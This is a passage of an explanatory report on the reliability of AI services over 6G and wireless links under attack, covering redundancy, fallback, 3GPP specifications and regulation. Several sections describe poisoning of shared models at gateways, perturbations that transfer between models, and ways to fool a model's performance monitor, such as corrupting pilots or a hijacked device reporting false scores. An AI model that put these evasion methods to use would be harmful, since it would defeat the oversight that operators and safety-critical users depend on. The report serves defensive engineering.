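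$$R = \Pr(T \le D)\times\Pr(\text{correct} \mid T \le D).$$

*Link availability* is the share of time in which a device has a working connection. *Model accuracy* is the share of correct answers on a test set, where inputs arrive undamaged and answers have no deadline. If 99.9% of the pump's requests get an answer in time and 98% of those answers are right, the service's reliability is 97.9%. A perfect radio link would raise it only to 98%.

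Most targets quoted for 6G concern how the network delivers data. According to Help Net Security, researchers at Harokopio University of Athens project an end-to-end delay of about 0.1 milliseconds, and 99.9999% reliability for uses such as remote surgery. Light travels about 30 kilometres in 0.1 milliseconds, so the server would have to be nearby. The AI model may also take far longer to run than the network takes to deliver the data. On a small device, even the simplest of Gopalakrishnan and Hailes' Wi-Fi sensing models would take about 11 times the projected delay.

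A target of 99.9999% allows one failure in a million, or about 32 seconds of complete failure a year. If an attack makes one request in ten fail, ten times as much attack time uses up the same allowance:

| Target | Complete failure allowed per year | Attack time that uses it up, if one request in ten fails |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 3.7 days |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 8.8 hours |
| 99.9999% | 32 seconds | 5.3 minutes |

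The last row applies only if nothing else goes wrong all year. An attack too brief to matter to the owner of a smart thermostat could therefore cause a remote surgery system to miss its target.

### Three services under attack

A request can fail because its data arrives late or never. It can also fail because the data arrives on time but is wrong, or because the model that answers it has learned something false. The consequences depend on the service:

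| Service | Data lost or late | Data delivered but wrong | Shared model corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled crane | The crane stops | The operator sees a clear path that is blocked | Every crane with the model overlooks the same obstacle |
| Health monitor | Help arrives later | A fall goes unreported | Falls go unreported for many wearers |
| Camera that shares its computation with a server | The answer misses its deadline | The server classifies distorted data | Every camera using the server gets the same error |

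A loss rate alone doesn't show how badly an attack would disrupt the crane's operation. Suppose the crane receives a command every 10 milliseconds and stops if five in a row are missing. If one command in ten is lost at random, five consecutive losses occur about every 18 minutes. If an attacker instead blocks the link for 100 milliseconds in every second, the average loss is still one in ten, but each burst removes ten commands in a row, so the crane could stop every second. Stopping is usually the safe response, so lost commands are less dangerous than a false picture of the crane's path.

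A health monitor, such as a wristband that detects falls, can store its readings during an interruption and send them later, and a delay of a few seconds does little harm. It can also send a regular "no fall" message so that the service can detect a lost connection. But if an attack makes the model misclassify a fall, the wristband still sends "no fall" on schedule, and the service can't detect the error by checking the connection.

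Counting every decision equally would hide this failure. A band that decides once a second makes 31.5 million decisions a year. If its wearer falls once and the fall spans three decisions, a model that never reports falls is wrong only three times and easily exceeds the 99.9999% target. The useful measures are the share of falls that the service reports in time and the number of false alarms.

The third service uses *split computing*. A camera runs the first layers of a neural network and sends the intermediate numbers to an edge server, which runs the remaining layers. Suppose the camera needs 5 milliseconds, the upload 8, the server 4 and the reply 3, a total of 20 against a deadline of 25. Zhai and colleagues' pilot injection cut the downlink data rate by 26%. The same cut to the upload rate would lengthen the upload to 10.8 milliseconds and the total to 22.8, still within the deadline.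 Their stronger attack roughly halved the downlink rate, and an equal cut to the upload rate would raise the total to 27.6 milliseconds, making every answer late.

If the camera sends its numbers in ordinary packets, the main danger is delay. If it uses joint source-channel coding, the server may instead classify distorted numbers without any sign of an error.

A corrupted model can do more damage than either, because it keeps failing after the attacker has left. Dang and colleagues point out that gateways, which may combine updates from several devices, are attractive places to poison a model or replace it. If a poisoned model gets one extra request in a thousand wrong and the operator takes 30 days to notice, the average over the year is 82 extra failures per million requests, 82 times what a 99.9999% target allows.

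### Few experiments reach the final answer

Researchers have rarely measured a whole service under attack. Zhai and colleagues measured nothing beyond the data rate, and Gajjar and colleagues ran no AI service over their radio link. Fallahreyhani and colleagues tested a classifier on the received pictures, but in simulation and without a deadline. Li and colleagues set a deadline but did not attack a model.

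None of these results can replace a measurement of $R$. Retransmission, spare time and repeated readings can each keep an error from affecting the answer, as the first camera example shows. Even a small radio effect, however, can make the service miss a tight deadline. A direct test would run the complete service with no interference, with noise and with a crafted perturbation of equal power, then count the correct answers that arrived in time. It would also need to keep retransmissions and fallback on and record how failures cluster.

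CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, likewise suggests that industry evaluate whether it can detect new forms of jamming, spoofing and evasion, and find out how they would affect service delivery. The agency also calls for test infrastructure that mimics real environments.

### Two paths that fail together

The usual way to make a service more reliable is to duplicate it. If the pump sensor can report over both the mobile network and the factory's Wi-Fi, and each path fails once in a thousand requests, the chance that both fail is

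$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Engineers often allow for shared causes with a factor $\beta$, the share of each path's failures that strike both paths together. With $p$ as the failure rate of one path, the joint rate is approximately

$$P \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

If only 1% of failures are shared, both paths fail together about 11 times in a million. That rate rises to one in a thousand, the same as with a single path, when all failures are shared.

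Data sent over two radio paths can easily lead to the same error when one model reads both copies. If an attacker alters the vibration reading inside the sensor, both paths carry the same false reading, and the bearing model makes the same mistake twice. A poisoned model can make mistakes even when the readings are correct. The duplicate path protects against lost data, provided that the attacker cannot block both radios, but it does not protect against false readings or a poisoned model.

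Official advice on rerouting has the same limit. The Global Coalition on Telecommunications (GCOT) is a group of governments that includes Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. Its principles for 6G recommend that networks detect disturbances themselves and move traffic to satellites or other carriers, starting with critical traffic (GCOT, 2026). GCOT also warns that devices might connect to false base stations during the switch. Rerouting the crane's video would help if a base station failed, but would not correct an obstacle detector that both routes depend on.

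Using different models reduces the risk of shared errors, but perturbations often transfer between models. If a perturbation always fools the first model and fools the second a quarter of the time, both fail on a quarter of attacked requests. An attacker who knows both models can also search for a perturbation that fools them together. The models also need different training data, because one poisoned dataset could corrupt both.

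When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If each is wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 3.9% of ordinary requests, or about 3,400 times a day at one request per second. A third model can settle most of these disagreements by majority vote, and under the same assumption the majority is wrong only 0.12% of the time. Running three models takes roughly three times the computation of running one, and all three must be kept up to date.

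### Monitoring a model in the radio link

An operator can also run one learned model, monitor its results and switch to a conventional algorithm when they get worse. This is called *fallback*. 3GPP's *R2 input to TR 38.843* (2023), a contribution to the organisation's study of AI in the radio link, includes fallback in its framework. A management function receives monitoring data and can select another model, deactivate the current one or return to operation without AI.

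Release 19 turned parts of this framework into specifications for beam management, CSI prediction and positioning. For beam management, 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* makes the base station responsible for monitoring models that run in the network, and its decisions about them are not visible to the device. For a model on the device, the base station starts the monitoring and decides how to respond based on either raw measurements or a performance score that the device calculates. A hijacked device could therefore report a false score for its own model.

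The text that introduced these features, 3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025), also covers functions that no longer suit current conditions. The device reports the change but does not switch off an active function itself. The network "should" then deactivate or release it, which in 3GPP's vocabulary is a recommendation. This keeps the network in control, but the device's report may have to cross the link under attack.

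Somebody also has to decide how bad is too bad. A proposal to 3GPP's radio performance group would monitor CSI prediction with a similarity score, the same quantity as the beam alignment used earlier. Let $s_{\text{AI}}$ be the model's score and $s_{\text{old}}$ that of conventional reporting. The model would have to satisfy two conditions over a sliding window:

$$s_{\text{AI}} \ge T_{\text{abs}} \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{AI}} - s_{\text{old}} \ge \Delta_{\min}.$$

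For example, suppose the limits are 0.8 and 0.05. If an attack lowers the model's score to 0.57 while conventional reporting stays at 0.75, both conditions fail, and falling back improves the beam. If the attack corrupts the pilots and lowers the model's score to 0.57 and the conventional score to 0.50, the model fails the first condition but still beats conventional reporting, so falling back would worsen the beam.

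Both examples assume that the monitor knows the true channel. In practice it may have to compare the model's prediction with a later measurement, and an attacker who corrupts the pilots throughout could distort both similarly. The score might then stay high while the beam misses the device. Checking for retransmissions or a drop in the data rate would be a useful second test, because these do not depend on the channel estimate alone.

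A short window reacts to random dips, while a long one lets more requests fail. Suppose fallback takes 10 seconds and one request in ten fails in the meantime. Each attack is then equivalent to one second of complete failure, so 32 attacks in a year would use up the failure time that a 99.9999% target allows, even if fallback works every time.

### What it costs to fall back

Conventional algorithms need resources that the learned ones were meant to save. Jayaweera, Bonfante and colleagues (2024) explain in *5G-Advanced AI/ML Beam Management* that when there are many beams to choose from, the conventional 5G procedure requires more measurements and reports, which increases the device's power consumption. A mains-powered camera could operate this way for days, but every extra measurement would shorten the life of a battery-powered sensor.

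The cell also loses capacity in a general fallback. If learned functions let it serve 120 cameras instead of 100, it can no longer serve 20 of them. An attacker could provoke that fallback without having to keep any model fooled. The operator can hold the extra capacity in reserve, which gives up much of the benefit of AI, or decide in advance which cameras to disconnect. GCOT's advice to rank traffic by importance would help here.

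Falling back to a conventional algorithm does not help if that algorithm is vulnerable to the same attack, such as replayed load readings or disturbed pilots. Before relying on the conventional algorithm, the operator has to test it under the attack that would trigger the fallback.

*Local operation* reduces the dependence on the network instead. The crane can have its own obstacle sensor and brake. The pump can shut down when vibration passes a fixed limit, although this crude rule will miss early signs of wear that the AI service would find. The split-computing camera could run a smaller model by itself. If that model is right 85% of the time and the server 95%, using the server is better until more than 10.5% of its answers arrive late:

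$$0.95\,(1-0.105) \approx 0.85.$$

If late answers are worthless, an attack that delays one answer in ten is almost enough to make it better for the camera to run the whole model itself. Doing so also takes memory and energy that the camera may not have.

The equivalent of fallback for a corrupted shared model is *rollback*, which restores an earlier version. Dang and colleagues recommend rollback or fallback policies for safety-critical deployments. To roll back, the operator has to keep old versions and work out when the poisoning began. If it began 30 days before anyone noticed, restoring a clean version loses a month of legitimate learning, and a device that is rarely online may keep using the poisoned version for some time after the repair.

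### Technical specifications

None of 3GPP's documents is a law, but a specification binds a manufacturer in practice when its equipment has to conform, for instance under a contract with an operator. Technical reports record studies and contain no requirements. 3GPP reserves the word "shall" for requirements, so it doesn't use the word in technical reports.

According to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025), Release 17 already specified management services for installing AI models, controlling their deployment, monitoring their performance and handling alarms. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, published the Release 19 version of the management specification as *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). In the radio specification, the Release 19 clauses on beam management and CSI prediction deal with models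 that no longer suit their conditions, but they do not mention an attacker or set a minimum performance under attack.

Security for AI in 6G is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026) was an unapproved draft. That month 11 companies and institutes, including Ericsson, Huawei and Nokia, proposed adding AI security to the study as a subject area in *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026), but left the threats and possible requirements blank. In *Designing 6G security*, Ericsson, one of the proposers, says it expects 3GPP's security group to write standards for protecting AI systems and for using AI in defence.

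The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body behind Open RAN, has more developed security specifications. They cover matters such as authentication, encrypted connections and permission to use an interface, and bind suppliers through conformance and contracts. GCOT praises their threat modelling and alignment with *zero trust*, the principle that a network should verify every component instead of trusting those already inside it.

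### European law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, binds makers of connected products sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product. Most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027, including assessing security risks, protecting data and essential functions, and supplying security updates.

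The regulation covers the pump sensor and any cloud processing that its maker provides and that the sensor needs for one of its functions. It excludes medical devices, which fall under separate EU legislation, so it covers an ordinary fitness band but not a health monitor sold as a medical device. The duties are general, and makers do not have to show that a model keeps any particular accuracy under attack.

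For AI systems classed as high-risk, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A network function's classification depends on its purpose, so Article 15 does not automatically cover every neural network in a base station.

### Official advice

The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* includes this taxonomy in its terminology and considers telecom uses such as anomaly detection. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) describes poisoning, evasion, backdoors and reverse engineering. These reports give engineers a common vocabulary that is useful in operators' contracts, but they do not themselves impose any duties.

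The 2026 report on 6G from an advisory council to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, has no legal force either. The council is subject to the law on federal advisory committees (FCC, 2026), and such committees can only make recommendations. Broadband Breakfast's *6G Could Introduce New Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Report Finds* (2026) lists manipulated algorithms and system-level failures among the risks in the report. Palindrome Technologies' *The Architectural Imperative of 6G* adds that the report identifies poisoning and evasion as high-probability risks, but wrongly calls the report's measures a "mandatory" baseline.

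Ericsson, which had a leading role in the work, lists six recommendations in *FCC CSRIC Prepares for 6G Security*. Two directly concern attacks on models: industry should write formal security standards for AI in critical communications and carry out a detailed threat analysis of 6G to inform binding requirements. The others mainly concern zero trust, encryption and agreement between 3GPP and O-RAN specifications.

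GCOT's principles are also advice, but they come closer to covering the reliability of a whole service. GCOT recommends checking the origin and quality of training data, testing models before, during and after deployment, and designing networks that limit disruption when AI fails and still allow people to intervene. It also recommends backups for satellite timing and positioning, which attackers can jam or spoof. A second source of position data would, for example, make it harder to attack a power allocation model with false locations.

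GCOT also wants international standards to measure resilience, using figures such as "time to full recovery" and "service availability under specific threat scenarios", but it sets no values for them. For the pump, an operator could specify the share of bearing faults that the service must report within a minute during an attack from a transmitter of stated power outside the fence. The operator could also specify how soon after the attack that share must return to normal.
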